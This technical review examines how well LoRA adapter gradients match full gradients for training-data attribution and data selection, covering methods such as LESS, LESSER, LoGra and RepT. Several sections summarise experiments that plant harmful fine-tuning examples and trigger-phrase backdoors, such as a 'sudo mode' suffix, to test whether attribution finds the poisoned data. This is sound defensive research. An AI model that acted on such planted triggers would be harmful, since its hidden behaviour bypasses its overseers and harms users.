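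This replacement is correct on average if the columns of the gradient are independent, have the same distribution and average zero. Zhou and colleagues describe these assumptions as idealized. For a single token, all columns of the gradient for B are multiples of the output derivative δ, so they generally aren't independent. The replacement could still work if the columns were uncorrelated across examples and similar in size. These conditions depend on A and the inputs, and rewriting the adapter in a way that mixes or stretches the columns can change whether they hold.

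As a result, HyperINF's score is not fully invariant even with no damping. Scaling all the columns by the same factor has no effect on the score, and neither does rotating them. But if M stretches one column more than another, the more stretched column gets more weight in both ggᵀ and the final score, and a single d by d inverse applied to every column can't undo the difference.

To compute the inverse, Zhou and colleagues use Schulz's method. Starting from a rough guess X for the inverse of a matrix C, it repeats

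X_new = X(2I − CX)

Each step squares the error matrix I − CX, so convergence is fast once the error is small. If the starting guess for 1/4 is 0.1, for example, the first four steps give 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. LiSSA reduces the error much more slowly and can diverge when the curvature is large.

In a test with random matrices, Zhou and colleagues found that only HyperINF's error stayed low as the dimension and the number of samples grew. DataInf's error became large, and LiSSA converged only in limited cases, such as with many samples. This is good evidence for HyperINF's inversion method, but it doesn't test replacing the curvature with ggᵀ, because the random matrices came from ordinary vectors.

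Zhou and colleagues report that, on models trained with LoRA, their method outperforms the other influence methods at finding mislabelled data and selecting training data. These tests cover the whole method, including the smaller matrix, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the more accurate inverse, or whether the method would select the same examples if the same adapter were written differently.

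## How closely do adapter-gradient scores match full-gradient scores?

The evidence suggests that adapter gradients can pick out useful groups of training examples, but it is much weaker on whether they rank individual examples as full gradients would. A direct test would score the same examples with both kinds of gradient, using one model at one checkpoint, and correlate the scores. Malladi and colleagues came close when they built classifiers from the full kernel and the LoRA kernel, but they compared the classifiers' accuracy rather than the similarities in the kernels. Other studies changed several things at once, or reduced the full gradient in a way that only resembles LoRA.

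### LESS

LESS made adapter gradients a common tool for choosing fine-tuning data. To build it, Xia and colleagues attached rank-128 adapters to the four attention matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks and trained them on a random 5% of the candidate pool for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. They then randomly projected the gradients, computed the Adam-scaled cosine similarity between candidate and query at each checkpoint, and summed the four values, weighted by each epoch's learning rate.

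Training on the top-scoring 5% gave an average score of 49.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for a random 5%. Both figures are averaged over three trials. The trials used different warm-up samples but the same optimization seeds, so the spread between them may not include variation from the initial values of A.

Xia and colleagues did not compare adapter gradients with full gradients. In their closest experiment, they scored examples with the pretrained model's gradients, without warm-up or Adam scaling, and reached only 46.2. The paper doesn't state which parameters these gradients covered, so the low score could come from either omission or from a different choice of parameters.

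Their main evidence is the performance of models trained on the selected data, which doesn't change much when the gradients do. Xia and colleagues selected data for Llama-2-13B using its own gradients and, separately, those of the smaller Llama-2-7B. The data selected with the smaller model's gradients gave slightly better results on one benchmark (54.6 against 54.0), clearly better results on another (57.5 against 54.6) and slightly worse results on the third (49.9 against 50.6). If gradients from a different model work about as well, good performance can't show that adapter gradients match full ones.

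We estimate that at B = 0, the random A in a rank-128 adapter on one matrix adds an error of at most about 0.09 to the score for two unrelated single-token examples. LESS adapts 128 matrices, so the error for the whole model would be about 0.008 if they carried equal weight, and higher if a few dominated. The later projection to 8,192 numbers adds an error of about 0.011. Both of these errors are small. A larger difference from the full gradient probably comes from LESS having no adapters on the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in each block.

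### Clean and contested examples in RoBERTa

Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, measured gradient similarity under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Steele trained RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. About 1,200 of the training examples each had labels from 100 people. Steele called an example clean if the labels mostly agreed and contested if they were heavily split. The LoRA run used rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices in each block.

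Steele tracked the cosine between the total gradient of the clean examples and that of the contested examples during training. Under full fine-tuning, the cosine began at about 0.95, dropped to between 0.20 and 0.40 after roughly 800 steps, and was around 0.25 by the middle of training. Under LoRA, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 and ended at 0.82.

The two runs produce different models, so their gradients differ in more than the parameters they cover, and the adapter itself may not be what makes different examples look alike. Both runs used the same learning rate, but the fully tuned model learned much more. Averaged over three seeds, its loss on clean examples fell by 1.05, compared with 0.59 for the LoRA model. A classifier that guesses evenly among three labels has a loss of about 1.10, so the fully tuned model probably had little left to learn from most clean examples. Their remaining gradient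 would come mainly from a few mistakes, which need not push the model in the same direction as the contested examples.

The random compression by A is unlikely to explain such a large gap. By the variance formula, rank-4 adapters on 24 equally weighted matrices would produce errors of about 0.1. Leaving out the other layers could have a larger effect, as could the difference in training paths.

The similarity measurement also comes from a single seed. Steele describes it as initial evidence about why loss on contested examples rises under LoRA but falls under full fine-tuning. One could isolate the adapter's effect by attaching an adapter to the fully tuned model at step 800 and computing both cosines there. If both were near 0.25, the difference in the original experiment would come from training, not the adapter.

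### One layer in place of the whole model

Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, compared full gradients with a reduced version at the same checkpoint. Their reduced version isn't LoRA. It is the gradient of the output layer alone, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into a score for every word or word piece in its vocabulary. For each token in the response, this gradient is

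(predicted probabilities − correct answer) × (hidden state)ᵀ

where the correct answer is a vector with a 1 for the right token and 0 elsewhere. All of these quantities are available once the model has made its prediction, so there is no need for a backward pass. Scoring a pool of 197,196 examples takes an estimated 3.2 hours on one GPU, compared with 56 hours for LESS.

Zhang and colleagues paired four language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with five target tasks, for 20 combinations. For each combination, they ranked between 1,903 and 3,000 candidates by the cosine similarity between each candidate's gradient and the gradient of the target examples. They did this once using gradients for the output layer and once using gradients for all the model's weights. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, and the medians for individual models ranged from 0.36 to 0.72.

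They then added the model's blocks back one at a time, starting from the last. The median correlation rose to only 0.65 with half of the blocks included and reached 1.00 with all of them. The information behind the full ranking is therefore spread through the network, so a method that omits half of the blocks can lose much of it.

The scores are more reliable for identifying the top candidates than for ranking candidates in order. Zhang and colleagues split each full-gradient score into a part from the output layer and a part from the rest of the network. Across candidates, the two parts had a median correlation of only 0.36. But among the tenth of candidates that ranked highest by the output-layer part, scores from the rest of the network were also above average in 19 of the 20 combinations.

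For the training experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared the examples selected by LESSER with those selected by LESS, which uses LoRA gradients. The two methods share no parameters, because LESS has adapters only on the attention matrices. LESS also scores examples at four warm-up checkpoints with Adam scaling, while LESSER uses the pretrained model. Unsurprisingly, they chose mostly different data. When each selected 5,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, they had between 214 and 505 in common, depending on the task, compared with about 127 for two random selections.

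The selected sets still produced similar models. Zhang and colleagues fully fine-tuned the four models on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, with three seeds each. Across all 60 combinations of model, task and budget, the scores for LESSER and LESS differed by 1.3 points on average. But LESSER and random selection differed by only 2.6 points on average, so the choice of data had a limited effect.

A method can do well on these tasks without resembling full-gradient selection, so task scores are weak evidence of how closely the two match. RDS+ compares hidden states and uses no gradients, yet for Llama-2-7B with 5,000 examples it averages 33.4 over the five tasks, compared with 32.7 for LESSER, 32.4 for LESS and 31.1 for random selection.

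A second experiment shows clearer differences between the methods. Zhang and colleagues divided the pool into ten equal parts by score, fully fine-tuned a model on the top 500 examples from each part, and measured its loss on the target examples. If the scores are informative, the loss should rise from the highest-scoring part to the lowest. The average rank correlation between a part's position and the resulting loss was 0.89 for LESS, 0.71 for LESSER and 0.06 for RDS+.

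The result for LESS is good evidence that LoRA gradients can be used to probe full fine-tuning. The scores came from adapters on the attention matrices, yet they ranked ten groups of examples nearly correctly for fully fine-tuned models. The test is coarse, with one training run per group, and it can't show whether LESS orders neighbouring examples correctly. Zhang and colleagues also didn't include a full-gradient ranking, so we don't know whether full gradients would have done better.

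### Why batches can agree when examples do not

Two methods can rank examples differently and still train a model in a similar direction, because training averages the gradients in a batch. Suppose each selected example's gradient has two parts. One has length 0.2 and points in a direction u that helps with the target task. The other has length 1 and is peculiar to the example, so it is perpendicular to u and to the peculiar parts of other examples. The cosine between two such gradients is

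0.04 / (0.04 + 1) ≈ 0.04

so the examples look almost unrelated. In the average of 128 of them, the part along u still has length 0.2, but the peculiar parts mostly cancel and their average has a length of only 1/√128, or 0.09. Two batches with no example in common then have a cosine of

0.04 / (0.04 + 1/128) ≈ 0.84

Each method only has to find examples with a large enough component along u. If the pool contains many such examples, two methods can choose different ones and produce nearly the same update.

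Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing full gradients for batches from each selection. The plain cosine was a poor measure, because even two random batches of 128 had a median cosine of 0.81. The gradients of typical batches share a large component, whatever the target task. Steele's cosine of 0.80 between two group totals may likewise reflect little more than what most examples have in common. The models and tasks differ, though, so the similarity between 0.80 and 0.81 could be a coincidence.

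To remove the common component, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average gradient of a random batch before taking the cosine. The median cosine was then 0.53 between two batches from the same LESS selection, a realistic upper reference point. It was 0.29 between a LESSER batch and a LESS batch, 0.03 between RDS+ and LESS, and about zero between random selection and LESS. LESSER and LESS therefore push the model in partly the same direction, even though they choose mostly different examples.

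Averaging removes errors that differ from one example to the next, but not errors that all examples share because they use the same A. We can look for shared differences between two methods by making the batches larger. If LESSER and LESS differed only in independent errors, their similarity should approach that between two LESS batches as the batch size grew. But the median ratio of the two similarities stayed between 0.58 and 0.66 across batch sizes from 64 to 512, which suggests that the methods also favour somewhat different directions. The pipelines differ in several ways, so we can't tell which difference is responsible.

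In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues replaced full gradients with output-layer gradients and left the rest of the selection method unchanged. In the first, they chose problems for reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and learns from rewards for correct ones. The score for each problem combined the gradients of 16 answers. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with full-gradient scores in the first round of selection, and 69% of the problems chosen were the same in both versions. The two versions reached the same final accuracy, averaged over two seeds.

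The other test used GRACE, a method for choosing a larger model to teach a smaller one. GRACE ranks candidate teachers using statistics of the small model's gradients on 2,048 responses from each teacher. Output-layer and full gradients gave almost the same ranking in three settings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and the same top teacher every time. They agreed much less on individual responses. Zhang and colleagues compared the 64 most central responses under each kind of gradient, and the overlap they report corresponds to only about 14 shared responses.

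These tests use full gradients, not LoRA, but they suggest that adapter gradients are riskier for attribution than for data selection. Data selection can tolerate errors in individual scores as long as the selected set is good on average, whereas finding which document taught a model a particular fact depends on the individual scores. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction and note that attribution may require information from layers throughout the network.

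### How many dimensions a score needs

To see how much compression costs, it helps to vary the amount of compression and keep the scoring rule the same. LoGra, a method from Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, makes this possible because it compresses the gradient of a layer from both sides:

compressed gradient = P_out G P_inᵀ

P_in reduces the layer's input to k_in numbers, and P_out reduces the output derivative to k_out numbers. In code, LoGra looks like a LoRA adapter with an extra small matrix between A and B. A acts as P_in, Bᵀ acts as P_out, and LoGra records only the gradient of the middle matrix. That matrix stays at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's output.

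LoGra records the gradient BᵀGAᵀ, while a LoRA adapter has two gradients, GAᵀ and BᵀG, apart from the scale s. LoGra also keeps its projections fixed, while LoRA learns B from data. Results for LoGra are therefore evidence about a similar kind of compression, not about LoRA itself.

LoGra and LoRA are close enough for a rough comparison of sizes. For two single-token gradients of length 1 with the same output derivative and perpendicular inputs, the error in LoGra's dot product under Gaussian projections has a standard deviation of about 1/√k_in, the same as for LoRA at B = 0 with rank k_in.

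In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) varied the size of LoGra's projection on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), using about 233,000 training examples from Wikipedia text. They divided the number of inputs and outputs of every layer by the same factor and measured the LDS. They compared the results with EK-FAC, the curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, which works with uncompressed gradients.

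| Method | Reduction on each side | Numbers kept from 768 inputs | Share of gradient entries kept | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 32 times | 24 | 0.1% | 0.137 |
| LoGra | 16 times | 48 | 0.4% | 0.214 |
| LoGra | 8 times | 96 | 1.6% | 0.312 |
| EK-FAC | none | 768 | 100% | 0.394 |

Each LDS value has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.01, which covers variation between queries but not between random projections. LoGra's score more than doubles as the number of values kept from 768 inputs rises from 24 to 96, but it remains below EK-FAC's. The last step in the table doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because EK-FAC also uses a different curvature approximation.

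If LoRA behaved the same way, ranks of 8 or 16 would be low for attribution, but this is an extrapolation because LoRA leaves one side of each gradient uncompressed. A larger projection also gives the curvature correction more directions to reweight, so methods that use plain dot products or cosines without the correction may gain less from it. Li and colleagues got an LDS of only 0.058 when they used plain dot products with the largest LoGra projection in the table.

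The size of the projected gradient still matters in larger models. Retraining these models many times takes too much compute, so Li and colleagues trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose. With OLMo-3-7B, they reduced each side of the gradient by a factor of 128 or 16, so that a layer's 4,096 inputs became 32 or 256 numbers, and kept the other settings the same. The probability rose by 0.50% with the smaller projection and 0.99% with the larger one. With the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus, it rose by 0.26% with a 256-fold reduction and 0.39% with a 64-fold reduction.

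Xia and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they varied the size of the projection they apply after LoRA. Increasing it from 1,024 to 8,192 numbers raised the average benchmark score from 48.4 to 49.7, compared with 46.0 for random selection. They ran each size only once. The effect may be smaller because an unstructured projection is already fairly accurate at 1,024 numbers, with an error of about 0.03. It may also be smaller because benchmark scores are less sensitive than LDS. The adapter stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at a different LoRA rank.

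Li and colleagues' method, LoRIF, shows that low rank is not a problem in itself. After a two-sided projection, LoRIF stores each example's gradient as a product of two thin matrices fitted to that example. With a fourfold reduction on each side and a rank of 1, it reached an LDS of 0.207, while LoGra needed about nine times as much storage to reach 0.214. A LoRA adapter can't adjust to each example because it applies the same A and B to all of them, and directions that suit one example may be poor for another.

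### Random directions and directions taken from data

Choe and colleagues also asked whether a projection should keep random directions or important ones. Their argument starts from the damping constant λ in an influence function. Suppose we break each gradient into components along the principal directions of the curvature matrix, and scale the components so that their average square is about 1. If λ_i is the curvature along direction i, the influence of a training example on a query is

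Σ λ_i / (λ_i + λ) × (training component i) × (query component i)

With λ = 0.1, a direction with curvature 10 gets a weight of 0.99, and one with curvature 0.001 gets 0.01. Damping therefore gives low-curvature directions almost no weight, so a projection that kept only the high-curvature directions should lose little. A random projection, however, mixes high- and low-curvature directions.

Choe and colleagues derived these directions from the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs and output derivatives. They tested both kinds of projection by retraining models on different subsets of the data. Data-derived projections did better than random ones for two image classifiers, but relatively poorly for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They suspect the poor result came from their procedure, which they designed for simple networks that don't apply the same weights to every token. They used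 random projections for their experiments with larger language models.

This leaves it unclear how much learned directions help in LoRA. Warm-up gives B output directions that come from data, much as a data-derived P_out would, while A stays close to its random start. The image results suggest that learned directions can help, but the GPT-2 result shows that they don't always help in language models. With either kind of projection, LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC but better than the other methods, which included plain gradient dot products and TRAK. A well-chosen compression can therefore preserve most of what is useful for predicting retraining, even though it discards nearly all of the gradient's entries.

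### What happens when some layers are left out

A higher rank or a larger projection can't recover gradients from matrices that have no adapter. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested how much the choice of matrices matters. They took gradients, without LoRA, for each of the 113 weight matrices in a fully fine-tuned OLMo model with 1.2 billion parameters.

A language model paraphrased 988 training examples. The test was whether each paraphrase's gradient was more similar to the gradient of its original than to those of four other examples with similar wording. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Comparing full gradients identified the original in 99.3% of cases, and using the gradient of just one matrix worked nearly as well for most matrices. The attention key matrices did worst, averaging 91.6%.

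In a harder version, the model received the paraphrased question and wrote its own answer. The full gradient found the original example only 21.8% of the time, which, with 988 queries, is hardly distinguishable from guessing. Two of the three types of feed-forward matrix averaged about 25%, as did the attention query and output matrices. The key and value matrices averaged 20.8% and 19.8%. It isn't clear that a method should succeed at this task, because other training examples may have influenced the model's new answer more than the original example did.

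Hinterleitner and colleagues then built small sets of matrices by repeatedly adding the one that most improved accuracy. In the easier version, a set with less than 5% of the parameters reached 99.8% accuracy. In the harder version, a small set reached about 36%. Because they chose the matrices to maximize the accuracy they report, part of the gain may not carry over to new queries. But the increase from 22% to 36% is large, which suggests that some matrices add mostly noise for this purpose.

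Random projection, by contrast, matched the full gradient's similarity scores almost perfectly in the easier version, using a projection 1% of the full gradient's size. This is expected, because 1% of this model is still about 12 million numbers. But the projection also reproduced the full gradient's weaknesses, and the selected matrices did better at finding the original example. When Hinterleitner and colleagues instead chose matrices to match the full gradient's scores, random projection still matched those scores better.

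A LoRA probe on a few layers selects matrices and then compresses the gradient within each one. LESS keeps all four types of attention matrix and leaves out the feed-forward layers, while Steele's adapters cover only query and value. Researchers usually choose matrices based on what trains well or saves memory, and Hinterleitner and colleagues' results give no reason to think the same choice is best for comparing examples. The results also mean that low agreement with the full gradient doesn't prove the scores are worse, because an adapter that happens to leave out uninformative matrices could disagree with the full gradient and be better at finding the right example.

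## Do adapter-gradient scores find the examples that caused a behaviour?

When researchers plant training examples that teach a model a behaviour, adapter gradients sometimes identify every planted example and sometimes do no better than guessing. The rule that turns gradients into scores accounts for much of this difference. It is less clear whether full gradients would do better, because these studies rarely compute both kinds of gradient on the same model.

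### Early failures with LoRA

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices, then scored the training examples with plain gradient dot products and two influence approximations, LiSSA and DataInf. For comparison, they also used RepSim, which compares the model's final-layer hidden states at the last token instead of gradients.

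One test mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Even a mostly harmless mixture raised the success rate of harmful requests on Llama-2 from 0.24% to 90.48%. The task for each method was to identify the training example that most influenced a harmful answer.

In other tests, the methods had to find training examples of the same class as the query, which was an emotion, a sentence transformation (such as reversing the word order) or a type of arithmetic problem. In the last test, the models learned to answer harmful requests only when the prompt ended with a phrase such as "sudo mode", and the methods had to find training examples with the same phrase.

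The table gives the percentage of Llama-2 queries for which the top-ranked example was a correct one. The figures for random guessing assume classes of equal size.

| Test | Random guess | Dot product | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 50 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 8 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 20 | 26.7 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
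| Sentence transformations, 10 classes | 10 | 14.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems, 10 classes | 10 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Trigger phrases, 5 phrases | 17 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

With 230 harmless examples, the dot product's accuracy was 0.1%, much worse than guessing. For a harmful answer about insider trading, it ranked an explanation of linear regression first. If errors varied independently across pairs of examples, accuracy would fall only to about 8%. The much lower accuracy suggests that the same few harmless examples came first for nearly every query. This can happen when some gradients are much longer than others, and Xia and colleagues had already found that dot products favour short sequences.

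RepSim's lead was smaller when the test was to find all the harmful examples instead of one. With 230 harmless examples in the mixture, RepSim's top 20 contained 51.3% of the harmful ones for Llama-2 and 16.1% for Mistral, compared with 13.4% and 10.7% for the dot product.

### Is the adapter to blame?

Li and colleagues offer three explanations, none of which concerns how LoRA compresses gradients. One is that the curvature correction does almost nothing. They argue that if the curvature matrix H has low rank, the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, which leaves the plain dot product. Their results fit this, since LiSSA's accuracy was usually within a point of the dot product's.

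But low rank alone doesn't remove the correction, which disappears only in directions where the curvature is much smaller than λ. Training gradients tend to lie in the few directions where a low-rank H has curvature.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning may not reach the minimum that influence functions assume. The accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated between checkpoints, while RepSim's stayed high.

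The third explanation is that changes in parameters predict changes in behaviour poorly. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same average amount, 0.13, but only the harmful data removed its refusals. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because they depend on the direction of a change as well as its length. For example, changes of (0.13, 0) and (0, 0.13) are equally long, but if the query's gradient is (−1, 0), only the first lowers the query's loss.

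We can't tell from this study whether the adapter contributed to the failures, because every run used LoRA and none computed full gradients. The dot product scored 98% on arithmetic problems, so adapter gradients of this kind can separate classes. RepSim succeeded, so the fine-tuned models' hidden states distinguished the examples, but full gradients might not have. By the variance formula, the random error for two unrelated single-token examples would be about 0.06 at the start of training, given rank-4 adapters on 64 equally weighted matrices. That seems too small to cause such severe failures, unless a few matrices dominated the gradient.

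The scoring rule is another candidate. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven LoRA-tuned models. Four used the same gradients, either raw, scaled to equal length, adjusted as Adam would adjust them, or corrected for curvature. Rankings from methods of the same type agreed only moderately, and gradient methods agreed little with methods based on hidden states or shared words.

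### One set of gradients, several scoring rules

Yu and colleagues tested the scoring rule directly in their Controlled Attribution Benchmark. In its main task, a Qwen3.5-4B model learns invented functions that each return a constant value. The function names and values are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. The training documents are about 140 words long and take forms such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The model must then complete a prompt such as "The output of f2(67) is". None of the training documents contains the prompt's wording.

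A harder version pairs each document with a distractor, a single line about another function that has the same wording as the query and the same value as the document. With 50 documents for each of 50 functions, the distractors bring the pool to 5,000. In this setting, as mentioned earlier, the plain dot product recovered 1% of the correct documents, no more than a random ranking would.

Yu and colleagues then changed the loss used to compute the gradients. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, which for one token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The replacement is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The derivatives with respect to p are −1/p and −1/(p(1 − p)), so

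gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

For a single token, both gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. At p = 0.99, it is only 1% as long as the other gradient. By the end of training, the model may predict the tokens that state a fact almost perfectly, so those tokens contribute little to a cross-entropy score. The score then comes mostly from tokens that the model still predicts badly, whether or not they relate to the fact.

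This change also alters what the score measures. Cross-entropy gradients estimate the effect of one more training step, which would be small for a fact the model has already learned. Log-odds gradients don't estimate that effect, but they may be a better guide to what the model learned from a token earlier in training.

The other change is to how token scores are combined into a document score. The usual rule averages over all tokens, which favours short documents. Suppose a 240-token document has ten tokens that score 1 and 230 that score 0. Its average is 0.04. A 12-token distractor with one token that scores 0.6 and the rest 0 averages 0.05, so it ranks higher. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document changes the scores to 1 and 0.06, so the longer document ranks higher.

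In the model where recall began at 0.01, using only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00. The next table gives the dot product's recall, averaged over three training runs and over datasets with different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
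|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Routing rules | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The change in loss is nearly enough to find the examples that caused a behaviour when the data contains no distractors. Document length also matters once distractors are added, and summing the log-odds scores of all tokens instead of averaging them raises recall from 0.05 to 0.85.

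Every score in a row comes from the same trained models and the same 129.9 million adapter parameters. For the function tasks, the adapter gradients therefore contained enough evidence to find the documents, but the usual scoring rule obscured it. This was true even though the model also learned embeddings for the new tokens, which Yu and colleagues left out of the gradients.

The experiment doesn't rule out a general advantage for full gradients. They can't improve on a recall of 1.00, but they might have beaten 0.01 under the original rule. The routing-rule task leaves more room for improvement. Its documents teach the model to send an item to one of two queues depending on a single property, such as whether a suitcase has a red strap. The queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties. Even with both changes to the scoring rule, the dot product found only 31% of the documents,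 and the curvature-corrected method EK-FAC found 55%. Word matching found all of them. The adapter may have lost some of the evidence, or the scoring rule may still be a poor fit for this task.

Compressing the adapter gradients further lowered recall more for routing rules than for functions. Yu and colleagues used LoGra's two-sided projection to reduce the gradients to 126,976 numbers, about a thousandth of their original size. With log-odds and the top ten tokens, recall fell from 0.99 to 0.93 for functions with distractors and from 0.31 to 0.16 for routing rules. Heavy compression can therefore have little effect on recall when a few tokens carry a strong signal, but halve it on a harder task.

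Two features of the benchmark limit how far these results apply. First, fine-tuning on such narrow data damaged the models. One model trained with distractors scored 19.7% on a general knowledge test, down from 49.5% before fine-tuning. Second, the distractors may have influenced the answers, because they taught the model the exact format of the query. Ranking them highly counts as an error in the benchmark but may be partly right.

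### Documents that state a fact and documents that matter

Cross-entropy gradients also fade without LoRA. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned all 300 million parameters of mT5-small on factual sentences. For each scoring method, they removed the 11,522 training examples it ranked highest for 50 facts, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on those facts fell. With dot products of gradients, accuracy fell 7 percentage points under cross-entropy and 22 under log-odds. With EK-FAC, it fell 30 points under cross-entropy and 44 under log-odds.

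This experiment also tests causes more directly than planted examples do. Removing every training example that stated one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. EK-FAC, using log-odds and the top ten tokens, selected just 28% of those examples, but removing everything it selected lowered accuracy by 46 points. Many of the other examples it selected seem to have taught the general pattern of an answer, because accuracy on other facts of the same type also fell, by about 14 points. Chang and colleagues found the same difference between examples that state a fact and examples that influence an answer.

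### Representation gradients under LoRA and full fine-tuning

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) followed up on the 2024 failures by using gradients with respect to the model's hidden states instead of its weights. Its method, RepT, takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, both from the same layer. RepT joins these two vectors into one and compares examples by cosine similarity.

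These vectors resemble the layer input x and output derivative δ that make up a token's full weight gradient. Each of an adapter's two gradients compresses one of them. RepT compresses neither, but it uses only two token positions.

Li and colleagues planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mixture, once with rank-4 adapters and once by updating all its weights. They then used RepT and several weight-gradient methods to rank the training examples by their estimated influence on the model's harmful answers. The table shows the share of harmful examples among the 100 ranked highest. A random ranking would give 0.05. RapidIn shuffles and compresses gradients before comparing them.

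| Method | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.851 | 0.283 |
| RapidIn | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| RepT | 0.999 | 0.998 |

LESS did much better with LoRA than without it, and took about half an hour instead of 140 hours. This suggests that the adapter did not discard the important evidence, since losing it should have made LESS do worse. RapidIn failed both with and without LoRA, so the adapter did not cause its failure.

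However, the two columns come from separately trained models, and gradients of any kind may reveal the harmful examples more clearly in one model than in the other. The LoRA result for LESS is also uncertain. In the paper's main comparison, LESS scores only 0.425 on what appears to be the same test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The two LoRA scores are further apart than 0.425 and the full fine-tuning score of 0.283. The comparison doesn't suggest that adapter gradients are worse, but it is weak evidence that they are better.

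The best weight-gradient method also depended on the task. For Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, 97.8% of LESS's ten top-ranked examples were correct in the harmful-data test, compared with 33.9% for TracIn. In a second test, where the planted examples gave silver the chemical symbol for sodium, TracIn reached 93.7% and LESS 55.1%. Both methods used the same adapter design in both tests, so the rank and choice of layers cannot explain the reversal.

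In a third test, the planted examples had a trigger at the start of the prompt and an insult in the response but were otherwise ordinary. LESS reached 24.2% and TracIn 6.0%, compared with 5% for guessing. Only a few tokens distinguished these examples from the rest, so averaging over all tokens could have hidden the difference, as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

RepT was correct at least 98% of the time in all three tests. Its advantage may come partly from its choice of tokens, because it did worse when Li and colleagues combined the vectors from all tokens. A comparison with adapter gradients restricted to the two token positions RepT uses would be fairer, but the study doesn't include one. The study also didn't retrain without the top-ranked examples. The results show that RepT recognizes the planted group, but not which of its members had the most effect.

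### Some adapters carry more evidence than others

A score for the whole model usually adds up the contributions of all its adapters, but some contributions are more useful than others. Li, Le and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned it with rank-128 adapters on 5,000 paintings in two styles and divided the 25.5 million adapter parameters into 128 groups by position in the network. They then computed LDS from each group's gradients alone.

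Groups in two of the later blocks, which build up the image's resolution, had by far the highest LDS, averaging 5.58%. Groups in the earlier blocks often contributed very little. Within the attention layers, the output matrices gave higher LDS than the query, key and value matrices that connect the image to the text prompt. The random scale that A gives each layer probably doesn't explain these differences. LDS is a rank correlation, so multiplying all of a group's scores by the same constant doesn't change it.

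Li and colleagues propose giving each group its own weight:

score = w₁ × (score from group 1) + w₂ × (score from group 2) + …

Suppose the score from group j equals α_j times the true influence plus independent noise with variance σ_j². Weights proportional to α_j/σ_j² then give the combined score the highest signal-to-noise ratio. These quantities are unknown in advance, so the method provisionally treats the highest-ranked training images as correct. It adjusts the weights to raise those images' average score relative to the overall size of the scores, then repeats with the new ranking. It never uses LDS to set the weights.

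For the paintings, the weights raised the LDS of the dot product from 17.6% to 22.0%, and that of D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models, from 22.7% to 25.2%. They also raised the dot product's LDS from 6.3% to 9.2% for a GPT-2 model trained without adapters, so full gradients have the same problem.

Weights can also change which kind of influence a method finds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on images that each illustrated a particular Pokémon, artistic style or background, then generated new pictures that combined all three. With equal weights, 19.4% of D-TRAK's ten top-ranked training images matched the new picture's subject and 61.8% matched its style. With weights learned for subjects, 50.6% matched the subject and 30.6% matched the style, even though none of the test subjects had appeared in the pictures used to learn the weights. The adapter gradients therefore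 contained much more information about the subject than the equally weighted score had shown.

These experiments don't show how much evidence about the training images each adapter loses. A group may score badly because its layer contains little of that evidence or because the adapter compresses it badly. Full gradients for the same layers would distinguish the two explanations.

### Scores from before fine-tuning

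An adapter probe often takes its gradients from a model that hasn't yet trained on most of the data, but this need not make its scores worse. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used TRAK to score 4,656 training sequences for GPT-2, before and after fine-tuning on them. They tested the scores against 50 models fine-tuned on random subsets. The scores from before fine-tuning did better, with an LDS of 0.182 compared with 0.161 after.

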